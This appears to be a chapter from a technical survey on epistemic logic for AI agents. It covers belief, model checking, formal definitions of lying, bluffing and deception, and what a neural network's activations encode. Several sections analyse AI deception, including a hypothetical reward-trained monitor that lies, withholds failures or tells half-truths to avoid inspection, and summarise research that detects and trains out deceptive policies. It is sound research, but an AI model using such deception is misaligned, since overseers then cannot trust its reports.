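Any threshold below 1 has the same problem if the lottery is large enough. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids it, but in a finite model where every state has nonzero probability, an agent then believes only what it knows. The program would have no belief about the server at green, and it could never be mistaken.

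Aucher follows Wolfgang Lenzen, who argued that the paradox comes from confusing two kinds of belief. The agent believes only weakly that any given ticket will lose, meaning that it finds this more probable than not, but it is certain that one ticket will win. Weak beliefs need not be consistent when taken together.

Friedman and Halpern identify the exact condition a plausibility measure must satisfy for an agent who believes two propositions to also believe their conjunction. For any pairwise disjoint sets A, B and C, if A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and A ∪ C is more plausible than B, then A must be more plausible than B ∪ C. A fair lottery with three tickets violates this condition because any two tickets together are more likely to win than the third, but no ticket is more likely to win than the other two together.

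They also show how to get from probabilities to a measure that satisfies the condition. The modeller lets faults become rarer and rarer instead of fixing their probability, and an agent believes φ if the probability of φ approaches 1. In the server example, the probability that the server is up, given a green light, approaches 1 as crashes and jams become rarer, so the program believes that the server is up. In the lottery, the probability that a given ticket will lose stays at 0.999, so the agent does not believe that the ticket will lose.

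### What the agent perceives

In all the definitions so far, an agent can have beliefs even if nothing inside it represents them. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Knowledge, Belief and Certainty*, instead make beliefs depend on particular parts of the agent's state. They divide the environment into a visible and an invisible part. The agent's state contains a percept, which is what its sensors report about the visible part and may be wrong. It also contains the set of invisible parts that the agent finds plausible. Three operators use these parts:

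- The agent *knows* φ if φ is true at every point with the same visible part as now.
- The agent is *certain* of φ if φ is true at every point whose visible part matches its percept.
- The agent *believes* φ if φ is true at every point whose visible part matches its percept and whose invisible part is in its plausible set.

Unlike K_i, this knowledge depends on the environment rather than on the agent's state. It covers whatever the agent could perceive with good enough sensors.

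In the server example, we can take the server's condition as the visible part and the sensor's condition as the invisible part. The program's percept is "up" when the light is green and "down" when it is red, and the program treats only a working sensor as plausible. In s3 the percept is "up". The server is up only in s1, so the program is certain that the server is up and believes it. Yet the program *knows*, in Su and colleagues' sense, that the server is down, because a working sensor would have shown that it is down.

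Agents in this logic can therefore know things they do not believe. But an agent that is certain of something is also certain that it knows it, as the professor is about the seminar.

Certainty, however, is not always introspective. When the light is red, the program is certain that the server is down, because the server is down in both s2 and s3. But in s3 the program would be certain that the server is up, so in s2 it is not certain that it is certain the server is down. Belief does not fail in this way here, because the plausible set excludes s3, where the sensor is stuck. In general, Su and colleagues need extra conditions to guarantee introspection. Without those conditions, belief satisfies only axiom K.

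Beliefs can also be inconsistent. In one example, a robot moves between four squares, and only the top right one is dirty. The robot believes that both squares on the right are dirty, and a broken direction sensor can make it mistake the top left square for the bottom right one. When it perceives itself at the bottom right, its beliefs depend on the points where that square is dirty. The model contains no such points, so the robot believes everything, including contradictions.

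Any definition that relies on possible points has a similar limit. An agent can consistently believe a false proposition only if that proposition is true at some point in the run space, so none of the five constructions can describe an agent that consistently believes that 8051 is prime.

### Checking belief with existing tools

A model checker for knowledge can check most of these beliefs without any changes, because they reduce to knowledge plus labels on states. With the assumption that the sensor is working, "the program believes that the server is up" becomes K_P(working ⇒ up). The part in brackets is false only in s2. No other reachable state has a red light, so the formula is true in s1 and s3. The modeller can then search for false beliefs with

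> EF(K_P(working ⇒ up) ∧ down)

This is true, and the run that leads to s3 shows how the false belief arises.

To define belief by plausibility, suppose each state has a rank, such as its number of faults, with lower ranks more plausible. Let best_i be true in a state of rank r if agent i knows there that the rank is at least r. This picks out the most plausible states in each cell, so B_i φ becomes K_i(best_i ⇒ φ). In the server example, best_P is true in s1 and s2. It is false in s3, which has rank 2, because the program cannot rule out s1, which has rank 0.

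Beliefs based on perception can depend on points outside the agent's current cell. The modeller can express these beliefs by adding an agent 0 whose local state never changes. Under observational semantics, this agent knows only what is true in every reachable state. When the program's percept is "up", "the program is certain of φ" becomes K_0(up ⇒ φ).

| Source of belief | Formula to check | What the modeller adds |
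|---|---|---|
| assumption α | K_i(α ⇒ φ) | a label for α |
| component j working correctly | K_i(g_j ⇒ φ) | a label for j's allowed states |
| plausibility | K_i(best_i ⇒ φ) | a rank for every state |
| perception, for percept v and plausible set Z | K_0((visible = v ∧ invisible in Z) ⇒ φ) | percepts, plausible sets and agent 0 |
| probability | none using only K | probabilities and a threshold |

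All four formulas work in MCMAS. For byzantine agents, *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* names MCK and DEMO as suitable model checkers. Lomuscio and Sergot used one program to compute all of a system's runs and another to check formulas about knowledge. In *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*, Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005) propose a model-checking method for belief, desire and intention, in which an agent's observations determine all three.

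Model checking belief takes about as much computation as model checking knowledge. With perfect recall, "the technician believes that the program believes φ" has alternation depth two, as does the corresponding formula about knowledge.

Checking threshold beliefs requires a tool that handles probabilities, such as the extension of MCK for probabilistic knowledge. With perfect recall, the undecidability described earlier applies to these beliefs too. In *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, Chen, Primiero and colleagues provide algorithms and a prototype for degrees of belief, which they tested on a case from aviation.

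### Where the normal points come from

These definitions seem to let the modeller stipulate the program's beliefs. If the modeller labels s3 as normal instead of s1, the program believes at green that the server is down, although nothing about the program has changed. The modeller has the same freedom when drawing the relation of a Kripke structure, and interpreted systems were supposed to remove it.

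The modeller has less freedom than in a Kripke structure, because one label determines many beliefs. The label "the sensor is working" fixes what the program believes at green and at red, and it can also fix the beliefs of the technician, who sees the server but not the light. In s3 the technician believes that the light is red, and therefore that the program believes the server is down, when the program actually believes it is up. To change one of these beliefs, the modeller has to change the label, which may change the others.

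Labels can also come from a source that others can check. Lomuscio and Sergot take theirs from a protocol, in diagnosis they come from the number of faults, and probabilities can be estimated from failure statistics. For a trained system, the training data might show which runs are normal.

Chen and colleagues obtain degrees of belief by counting states, which takes even less input. But the degrees then depend on how finely the model describes the world. At green, the server is up in one of two states, so the degree of belief that it is up would be 1/2 however rarely the sensor sticks. If the modeller distinguishes two ways of sticking, there are three states and the degree drops to 1/3.

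The objection has more force when belief is meant to explain behaviour. Suppose that when the light is green, one program announces "up" and another sends someone to inspect the server. If both have the same local states and the modeller uses the same labels, they have the same beliefs, although only the first acts as if the server were up. The labels show what a green light supports under normal conditions, not what either program assumes. Su and colleagues' account is tied more closely to the agent itself, but the modeller still has to decide that a green light counts as perceiving "up".

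People seem to care a great deal about the link between belief and behaviour. Ying and colleagues showed 41 participants animations of a player searching boxes for keys, and asked them to rank statements about the player's beliefs. The rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with how well each belief explained the player's moves, but only 0.36 with the probability that the statement was true. None of the five constructions requires a belief to influence what the agent does, so a modeller who wants to explain behaviour has to test this separately, for example by changing the light to red and checking whether the program acts differently.

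## Lying, bluffing and deception as formulas

When an agent asserts φ, it may believe φ, believe that φ is false, or have no belief either way. Combining say_i with a belief operator B_i gives a formula for each case:

| Act | Formula |
|---|---|
| truthful assertion | say_i(φ) ∧ B_i φ |
| lie | say_i(φ) ∧ B_i ¬φ |
| bluff | say_i(φ) ∧ ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i ¬φ |

If the agent's beliefs are consistent, every assertion is exactly one of the three. Under the basic definition of belief, K_i(α ⇒ φ), an agent that knows α is false believes everything, so each of its assertions would be both truthful and a lie.

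*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) distinguishes the same three acts. An assertion is "truthful" if the speaker believes it, so a truthful assertion can be false and a lie can turn out to be true.

### Other names and stricter definitions

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig expressed lying in a modal logic in *A logical account of lying* (2010). Their *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2014) adds other kinds of dishonesty and uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for a bluff. Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who advises clients to buy stocks with no idea whether this is the best strategy. Frankfurt distinguished the two, because a bluffer typically tries to convey something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is false.

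Sakama and colleagues also require a liar to intend that the hearer believe the lie. If I_i φ means "agent i intends φ", then i lies to j that φ if

> say_i(φ) ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ

This excludes jokes and metaphors. It also excludes a case from the philosopher James Mahon, in which a crime boss tells a man he knows to be an undercover FBI agent that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. To cover such cases, Sakama and colleagues define a second kind of lie, with I_i B_j B_i φ as the intention. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama 2011) formalises and compares twelve definitions from the philosophical literature. Van Ditmarsch leaves intention out, as do the three formulas in the table.

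Agents who are aware of their own beliefs cannot bluff about them. Someone who is unsure whether it is raining bluffs by saying "It is raining", but lies by saying "I believe that it is raining", because they believe they have no such belief. Van Ditmarsch would rather count both statements as bluffs, and shows how to rewrite any statement to remove the difference.

### Classifying the server example

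Suppose the monitoring program assumes that its sensor is working. It then believes that the server is up when the light is green and down when the light is red, which gives six cases:

| State | Light | Program says | Program believes | Act | Statement is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | green | "up" | up | truthful | true |
| s1 | green | "down" | up | lie | false |
| s2 | red | "down" | down | truthful | true |
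| s2 | red | "up" | down | lie | false |
| s3 | green | "up" | up | truthful | false |
| s3 | green | "down" | up | lie | true |

Saying "up" in s3 is the honest error. Saying "down" in s3 is a true lie, because the stuck sensor has misled the liar. None of the six cases is a bluff, since this program always has a belief about the server. If belief requires a probability of at least 0.999, then with the failure rates used earlier the program has no belief about the server when the reading is green, and saying "up" becomes a bluff in both s1 and s3.

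The check from an earlier section, AG(say_P(up) ⇒ K_P up), fails the honest program as well as the one that says "up" at red to hide failures. Replacing knowledge with belief separates them:

> AG(say_P(up) ⇒ K_P(working ⇒ up))

The honest program passes. The program that hides failures does not, because in s2 the sensor is working and the server is down.

Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* defines a lie as saying p while knowing that p is false. This formula, say_i(p) ∧ K_i ¬p, holds for the lie in s2, where the program knows from the red light that the server is down. It does not hold for the lies in s1 and s3, where the program says that the server is down while believing, but not knowing, that it is up. It also does not distinguish the lie in s1 from the honest error of saying in s3 that the server is up, since in both cases the program says something false without knowing that it is false.

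Formulas built from basic facts, say_P, K_P and temporal operators cannot always distinguish a lie from a sincere statement, however complicated they are. Two programs might both say "up" whenever the light is green. One assumes that the sensor is working, so it believes what it says. The other assumes that the sensor is stuck whenever the light is green, so it is lying. If the programs have the same local states and the same run space, every such formula has the same truth value for both at every point. For example, K_P(working ⇒ up) is true for both when the light is green, but it expresses a belief in "up" only for the first, because only the first assumes that the sensor is working.

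### What a lie does to the hearer

Dynamic epistemic logic treats an announcement as an operation that turns one Kripke structure into another. For true announcements, logicians usually delete the worlds in which the announcement is false. This doesn't work for lies, because it would delete the actual world. Van Ditmarsch instead deletes the hearer's links to worlds in which the speaker does not believe the announcement, so the hearer no longer considers those worlds possible. The worlds and the speaker's links remain.

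Suppose an operator can see neither the server nor the light, and considers a stuck sensor too unlikely to take into account. Whatever the actual state, she considers only s1 and s2 possible. When the program says "up", she drops s2, because in s2 the program believes that the server is down, and she now believes that the server is up. The effect on her is the same whether the program is right in s1, lying in s2 or mistaken in s3. If she had also considered s3 possible, she would have kept it, because in s3 the program believes that the server is up. She would then believe only that the program believes what it says.

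An axiom captures the different views of speaker and hearer. Let [lie_i φ]ψ mean that ψ is true after i lies that φ, and let [truth_i φ]ψ mean the same for a truthful announcement. For a hearer j,

> [lie_i φ] B_j ψ ⇔ (B_i ¬φ ⇒ B_j [truth_i φ] ψ)

Agent i can lie that φ if i believes φ is false, written B_i ¬φ. After the lie, the hearer believes whatever they would expect to be true after a truthful announcement of φ. The axiom for the liar's own beliefs has [lie_i φ] on both sides, because the liar is aware of lying. With axioms like these, one can rewrite every formula about announcements as a formula about beliefs alone.

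A lie can also contradict what the hearer already believes. If the operator has just seen the server crash, she considers only s2 possible, and the announcement "up" removes that as well. With no possible worlds left, she believes everything. Van Ditmarsch models three kinds of hearer:

- Credulous hearers accept every announcement, even if their beliefs become inconsistent.
- Sceptical hearers ignore announcements that contradict what they believe.
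- Revising hearers accept the announcement and give up the beliefs that conflict with it. This requires a ranking of worlds by plausibility.

In games where everyone expects lies, hearers may not believe anything they are told. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Sietsma (2012), in *On the Logic of Lying*, analyse liar's dice as such a game and implement their analysis in the model checker DEMO.

Some lies become true once the hearer believes them. Suppose the server is down and the operator has no belief about it. The program sends her the message, "Either the server is up, or you believe that it is up." This is false. The operator is aware that she has no such belief, so she concludes that the server is up. She now believes it, which makes the statement true. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study false formulas that become true when someone announces them.

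A lie can also come true through the hearer's reply. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch adapts, Anne and Bill each hear a natural number, and both know the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out that she has 0, because she would then know that he has 1.
2. Bill lies and says that he knows Anne's number. She had considered 1 and 3 possible for him. If he had 1, he would know that she has 2, because she has ruled out 0. She therefore concludes that he has 1.
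3. Anne says that she knows Bill's number, which is an honest mistake.
4. Bill had considered 2 and 4 possible for Anne. If she had 4, she could not have believed him, so she must have 2. He now knows her number, as he had claimed.

An interpreted system needs no special operation for announcements, because a message simply becomes part of the hearer's local state. If the run space includes runs in which the program lies, an operator who hears "up" learns only that the program said so. She can still believe that the server is up, on the assumption that the program is honest and its sensor works:

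> K_O((honest ∧ working) ⇒ up)

If she can see that the server is down, her beliefs become inconsistent under the basic definition, as a credulous hearer's would. Under the variant in which an agent falls back on what it knows, she disregards the message, as a sceptical hearer would.

### From lying to deceiving

Whether someone lies depends only on the speaker, but deception also requires the hearer to end up with a false belief. Sakama and colleagues therefore add a causal operator to their logic. In their definition, i deceives j by lying if i's lie that φ brings about B_j φ.

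The causal condition is necessary. They criticise an earlier definition that requires only that i intends j to believe φ, that i believes φ to be false, and that j believes φ. That definition would make i a deceiver even if j had picked up the belief elsewhere and i had done nothing.

Their own formula does not require φ to be false. If the program says "down" in s3 and the operator believes it, she counts as deceived under the formula even though her belief is true. Adding ¬φ to the definition fixes this.

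Deception doesn't require a lie or even a false statement. Sakama and colleagues define two other routes:

- *Withholding information* means not communicating something one believes, with the intention that the hearer not believe it. An example is a job applicant who does not mention a criminal record.
- A *half-truth* is a statement the speaker believes, made so that the hearer will draw a conclusion the speaker believes to be false. John tells Mary that he has a permanent job so that she will expect him to have a stable income, but he does not tell her that the company is almost bankrupt.

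A lie or a bluff becomes deception if it produces the belief the speaker intended. A liar who says φ also withholds information, namely their belief that φ is false.

### Belief and intention read from behaviour

In these logics, belief and intention are basic operators. In 2023 Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt instead defined both by how an agent would act if circumstances were different. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams of the variables in a game, with arrows that show what depends on what. Some variables are matters of chance, some are agents' decisions, and some are the agents' utilities, or payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definitions:

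- An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- An agent *intends* an outcome, relative to some alternative policy, if it would be willing to switch to that policy were the outcome certain to happen anyway.
- S *deceives* T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

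They illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees this move but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

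In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The signaller earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 if it honestly retreated when weak. A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception:

- The target does not attack, just as if it had observed a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.
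- If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3 and always defending only 2.9. The signaller would switch to honesty, so it intends to prevent an attack.
- The signaller does not believe that it is strong.

The last condition holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can observe it. Under the clause for K_i, a weak signaller knows that it is weak. If defending counts as saying "I am strong", a weak signaller is lying if its beliefs include what it knows, but only bluffing if its beliefs are defined by its behaviour. The definition of deception covers both cases, because S only has to lack the belief φ.

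Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests these conditions in every possible situation of a game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. They compared it with a method that stops the signaller from learning to influence the target. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy. In their other game, the target must guess a number that only the signaller sees. The signaller usually gains from a correct guess, but in 10% of games it gains more from a particular wrong one. With the method that blocks influence, the signaller learned nothing, because it can gain only by influencing the target. The deception check again produced the best honest policy. With neither safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive in both games.

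Both games have only one round, and the target's policy is fixed. Testing every situation may be intractable in larger games, and the method needs a policy known to be safe from the start.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent definitions of AI deception differ mainly in what they require of the speaker. In *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, a system deceives if its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and to act in a way that benefits the system, whether or not it intends to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires that the system privately maintain an accurate representation of the facts while misleading another agent with false information.

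*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and treats deception as a language model's deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The attempt counts as deception even if the hearer ends up believing nothing false. Sakama and colleagues would call an unsuccessful case attempted deception.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) focuses on why a system produces a misleading output. One language model may repeat a common misconception because its training made those words likely, while another may choose the same words because they will mislead. Definitions based on behaviour alone group these cases together, which can be useful for classifying risks but does not explain why the model chose the output. The distinction is close to the test for intention in causal games, which checks whether the agent would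 still choose its policy if the misleading effect no longer mattered.

We can apply a definition that mentions the speaker's beliefs only if we can find out what those beliefs are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs are harder to identify in language models than in people or animals, because what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

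### Silence, true statements and accidents

The server example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose an operator relies on a trained program to report failures and inspects the server only if she believes it is down. The program receives a reward for every hour without an inspection. In each of the following cases, she wrongly concludes that the server is up. In the first three, the program acts as it does in order to prevent an inspection.

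| What the program does | Lie | Deception with intention (Sakama) | Deception in causal games | Functional deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| says "up" at red | yes | yes, by lying | yes | yes |
| stays silent at red | no | yes, by withholding | yes | yes, if silence is a signal |
| says at red "The server was up when I started" | no | yes, by half-truth | yes | yes |
| honestly says "up" in s3 | no | no | no | yes |

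Some philosophers hold that an omission is never a lie, but van Ditmarsch holds that it can be one when the protocol is common knowledge. For example, a muddy child who knows that it is muddy can lie by not stepping forward when the rules require it. If everyone knows that the monitoring program reports failures, the modeller can likewise count its silence as saying "up", which makes silence at red a lie. In causal games, silence needs no special treatment because it is one of the possible values of a decision.

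The definition in *Lessons from a Chimp* mentions false information, so it seems to exclude both silence and the true statement about the past. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* counts concealing facts as deception, which covers silence.

The definition of a half-truth excludes the common case in which the speaker believes that the hearer already holds the false belief. If the program knows that the operator already thinks the server is up and merely reassures her, it is withholding information but not telling a half-truth.

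The honest error in s3 counts as deception only under the functional definition, because the program benefits from it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a similar, older dispute. Critics found the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad because it includes accidents. Some therefore require intention, while others allow deception even if the deceiver does not believe that the statement is false. Counting accidents can make sense when measuring how often users end up misled. An engineer who wants to prevent the problem needs to separate accidents from other cases, because a new sensor would fix the honest error but not the silence at red.

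### What a model checker can evaluate

Most parts of these definitions are within reach of existing tools once the modeller has supplied some information.

| Part of the definition | What the tool can do | What the modeller supplies |
|---|---|---|
| assertion | look up a variable | which outputs count as asserting φ |
| speaker's belief | evaluate a formula with K_i | an assumption, plausibility ranks or probabilities |
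| hearer's false belief | evaluate B_j φ ∧ ¬φ | the same for the hearer |
| effect of an announcement | update the model | how the hearer treats unbelievable statements |
| cause | compare two versions of the model | what the speaker would have done instead |
| intention | depends on the definition | rewards and an alternative policy, or a relation drawn by hand |

The first two rows are enough to check for lies and bluffs. Nested beliefs, such as the crime boss's intended effect on the agent, also require nested operators, which can take a lot of computation to check if agents have perfect recall.

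Tools for dynamic epistemic logic, such as SMCDEL, can model announcements directly. Behnke and colleagues describe a type of model in which, for each agent, a formula specifies which states the agent considers possible from each state. An agent need not consider the actual state possible, so its beliefs can be false. They prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete for these models, as it is for the models of knowledge that SMCDEL uses.

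Whether a lie caused a false belief depends on what the lie is compared with. Suppose the program says "up" in s2 and the operator believes it. If the program had said "down", she would have believed that the server was down, so the lie seems to have caused her false belief. But if the program had stayed silent, she would have assumed that the server was up anyway. Sakama and colleagues allow lies that cause someone to keep a false belief to count as deception, but a simple comparison with silence would miss such cases.

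Intention is the hardest part to formalise, because researchers have not agreed on its semantics. Sakama and colleagues model intention as a separate relation between worlds. The modeller can choose this relation almost freely, so it is not grounded in the agent's states. In this model, agents also intend every logical consequence of what they intend, and every theorem of the logic.

Causal games derive intention from rewards and possible policies, but the intention found depends on the alternative policy the modeller chooses. In the war game, the signaller intends to prevent an attack relative to the honest policy but not relative to a policy of always retreating. If the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would earn 2.1 on average by always retreating and 2.9 by always defending, so it would have no reason to switch to retreating.

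The definition also applies only to agents that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A monitoring program with a fixed rule to report "up" at red has no intentions in this sense, even if its designer wrote the rule to hide failures. In Sakama and colleagues' logic, the modeller could give the same program an intention to deceive without changing its code.

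## Choosing the local state and the runs for a neural network

The server example specified the monitoring program's local state and the possible situations from the start. To apply the clause for K_i to a trained neural network, a modeller has to choose what counts as the network's local state, which runs are possible and what makes a basic fact true, and each choice can change what the network knows by that clause.

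### A network with one unit

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged.

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. Its only unit computes

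> h = ReLU(x − y)

Suppose the local state is h, and each of the nine possible inputs is a separate run.

| h | Inputs (x, y) | What the network knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) | x is at most y |
| 1 | (1,0), (2,1) | x is y + 1 |
| 2 | (2,0) | x is 2 and y is 0 |

If the modeller instead takes x − y, the sum before ReLU, as the local state, the six inputs in the top row split into three cells, so the network also knows by how much y exceeds x. The modeller can also keep h as the local state and change the runs. If the input (2,1) never occurs, a network with h = 1 knows that x is 1 and y is 0.

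### Candidates for the local state

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. Each layer of such a model computes a list of activations for each token, using attention to draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token's activations in the final layer determine the prediction. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers per token and layer, called keys and values, which attention needs when processing later tokens.

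| Local state | Consequence for K_i |
|---|---|
| tokens in the context | the model knows whatever is true in every run where it has received exactly this text |
| activations at one layer | it knows at most what it would know from the tokens |
| stored keys and values | the same limit applies, but the state grows with the text |
| weights | they add nothing unless they differ between runs |
| external memory, such as a file of notes | the model knows what the file implies, even if it never opens the file |

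An agent with a finer local state knows every ordinary fact it would know with a coarser one. One local state is finer than another if it determines the other, as the tokens determine the activations when the weights are fixed. Two points with the same finer state then also have the same coarser state, so every finer cell lies inside a coarser cell. A fact that holds throughout the coarser cell therefore holds throughout the finer one. As with memory, this doesn't extend to statements about what the agent doesn't know.

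Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, so using a whole layer as the local state never gives more knowledge of the prompt than using the layer below it. A single token's activations can give more knowledge than the same token's activations one layer below, because attention brings in information from other tokens. The data processing inequality is a similar rule in information theory. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) uses it to bound how much a model can recall from its internal state.

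### Different prompts, different activations

The toy network gives the same activation for six different inputs. One might expect a language model to merge prompts in a similar way, especially long ones that differ in a single word. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in exact arithmetic this has probability zero. If the initial weights are random, two different prompts almost surely give the last token different activations in the final layer. The proof has four steps:

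1. Take two prompts and consider the distance between their activations as a function of the weights. If all parts of the network are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), this distance is either 0 for all weights or 0 only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. Some weights separate the two prompts, for example by directing attention to the first token where they differ. The distance is therefore not always 0.
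3. A model has a maximum prompt length, so there are only finitely many pairs of prompts. All the exceptional sets together still have no volume, and random initial weights have probability zero of falling into them.
4. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore almost surely avoids the exceptional sets too.

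The theorem thus covers untrained networks as well as trained ones. It doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU has a kink at 0. In the toy network, if both weights are negative, every input gives h = 0. Weights drawn independently and symmetrically around zero are both negative a quarter of the time, so collisions there are not rare. Transformers pass each layer's input around its units, so ReLU need not cause collisions in them. All 18 modern language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth functions.

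The result concerns prompts, not arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that attention and other parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output, but considers the models invertible when their inputs are restricted to actual language.

The cells for activations are therefore the same as the cells for prompts, so K_i is the same whether it is computed from the activations or from the prompt. If one line of a long error log in the prompt implies that the server is down, the model knows in this sense that the server is down, even if its weights are random and its output is gibberish. Using only the output probabilities would not change this, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to them.

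K_i thus measures which information is present, not which information the model uses. In one experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The next word was always "dog", so the passages did not matter for the prediction, but no two passages led to the same activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a program, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from activations. It works through the prompt one position at a time, trying tokens until the activations match. With the language model GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the activations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the last token's activations alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there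 is a single correct answer but it is difficult to compute. SipIt gives an outside observer algorithmic knowledge of the prompt, but this doesn't mean that the model itself can extract the same information.

A probe is a small program trained to read a fact from a model's activations. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find information from the prompt, the activations still contain it. By the same reasoning, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information.

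To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect, and the results can be hard to interpret. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) identified 128 directions in which small changes to a middle layer of Mistral-7B should affect the model's predictions most. Removing these directions entirely hardly changed the predictions, but keeping only these directions ruined them. The pattern was reversed in GPT-2 models.

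### Rounded and nearly equal activations

The theorem cannot hold for all prompts on real computers, because they store numbers with limited precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token's activations in one layer are 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model has about 128,000 different tokens, so each token in a prompt can carry almost 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some of these prompts must share the same activations. This argument doesn't apply to the stored keys and values, because they grow with the prompt. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) also assumes limited precision, and derives a limit on how many different sequences a transformer can produce from prompts of a given length.

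Collisions seem to be rare at normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in about five billion pairs of prompts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports a similar test with 100,000 texts, which found none at 16 bits or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding causes no collisions if it moves each activation vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them.

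Some pairs of prompts produce final activations that get closer as the prompts get longer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy whose last token is repeated. If the influence of a token's position fades with distance, the two final activations become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. They still differ in exact arithmetic, but at some length a computer will round them to the same value, and the model then cannot know which of the two sequences it received.

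Counting activations as the same local state whenever they are close enough is a problem because closeness is not transitive. Activation a can be close to b, and b to c, although a is not close to c. Suppose values of h in the toy network count as indistinguishable when they differ by at most 1. Let φ be "x exceeds y by at most 1", which is false only for the input (2,0), where h = 2.

| h | Values it cannot rule out | K φ | K K φ | K ¬K φ |
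|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | true | false | false |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | false | false | false |
| 2 | 1, 2 | false | false | true |

At h = 0, the network knows φ but doesn't know that it knows φ, because it cannot rule out h = 1. At h = 1, it doesn't know φ and doesn't know that it doesn't know φ, because it cannot rule out h = 0. Both introspection principles of S5 therefore fail, although whatever the network knows is still true. Never being wrong is also no longer equivalent to asserting only what one knows. A network that asserts φ exactly when h is 0 or 1 is never wrong, but at h = 1 it asserts φ without knowing it.

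Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, discusses a similar problem with coffee. Nobody can taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes, but everyone can taste the difference with a thousand. In Halpern's model, a robot's sensor measures sweetness in steps of ten grains, with small errors, and the robot reports that two cups are equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one step. Being reported as equally sweet is therefore not a transitive relation, although having the same reading is.

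The same approach works for the toy network. Suppose a later unit receives h with an error of −1, 0 or 1, and the modeller uses this reading as the local state. A reading of 0 can come only from h = 0 or h = 1, so the network knows φ and knows that it does. A reading of 1 can come from any value of h, so the network doesn't know φ and knows that it doesn't. Introspection holds again because the modeller has moved the imprecision from the definition of knowledge into the runs. Rounding h to fixed steps would also restore introspection, but it would assign different local states to two almost equal activations on either side of a boundary.

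### Which runs are possible

With the local state fixed, adding runs can only reduce the set of ordinary facts an agent knows, because each new point may be a counterexample. Suppose the runs pair every possible text with every possible state of the world. A model that reads "the server is down" knows what the text says, but not whether the server is down, because someone could have typed the same words while the server was up.

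A modeller can instead include only the texts that occur in the model's actual use. If a program writes all the prompts and copies the colour of the sensor light correctly, a model that reads "light: red" knows that the server is down. For a public chatbot, this restriction excludes few texts, since users can type almost anything. The modeller could weight each text by how often it occurs, but this would give a degree of belief rather than knowledge.

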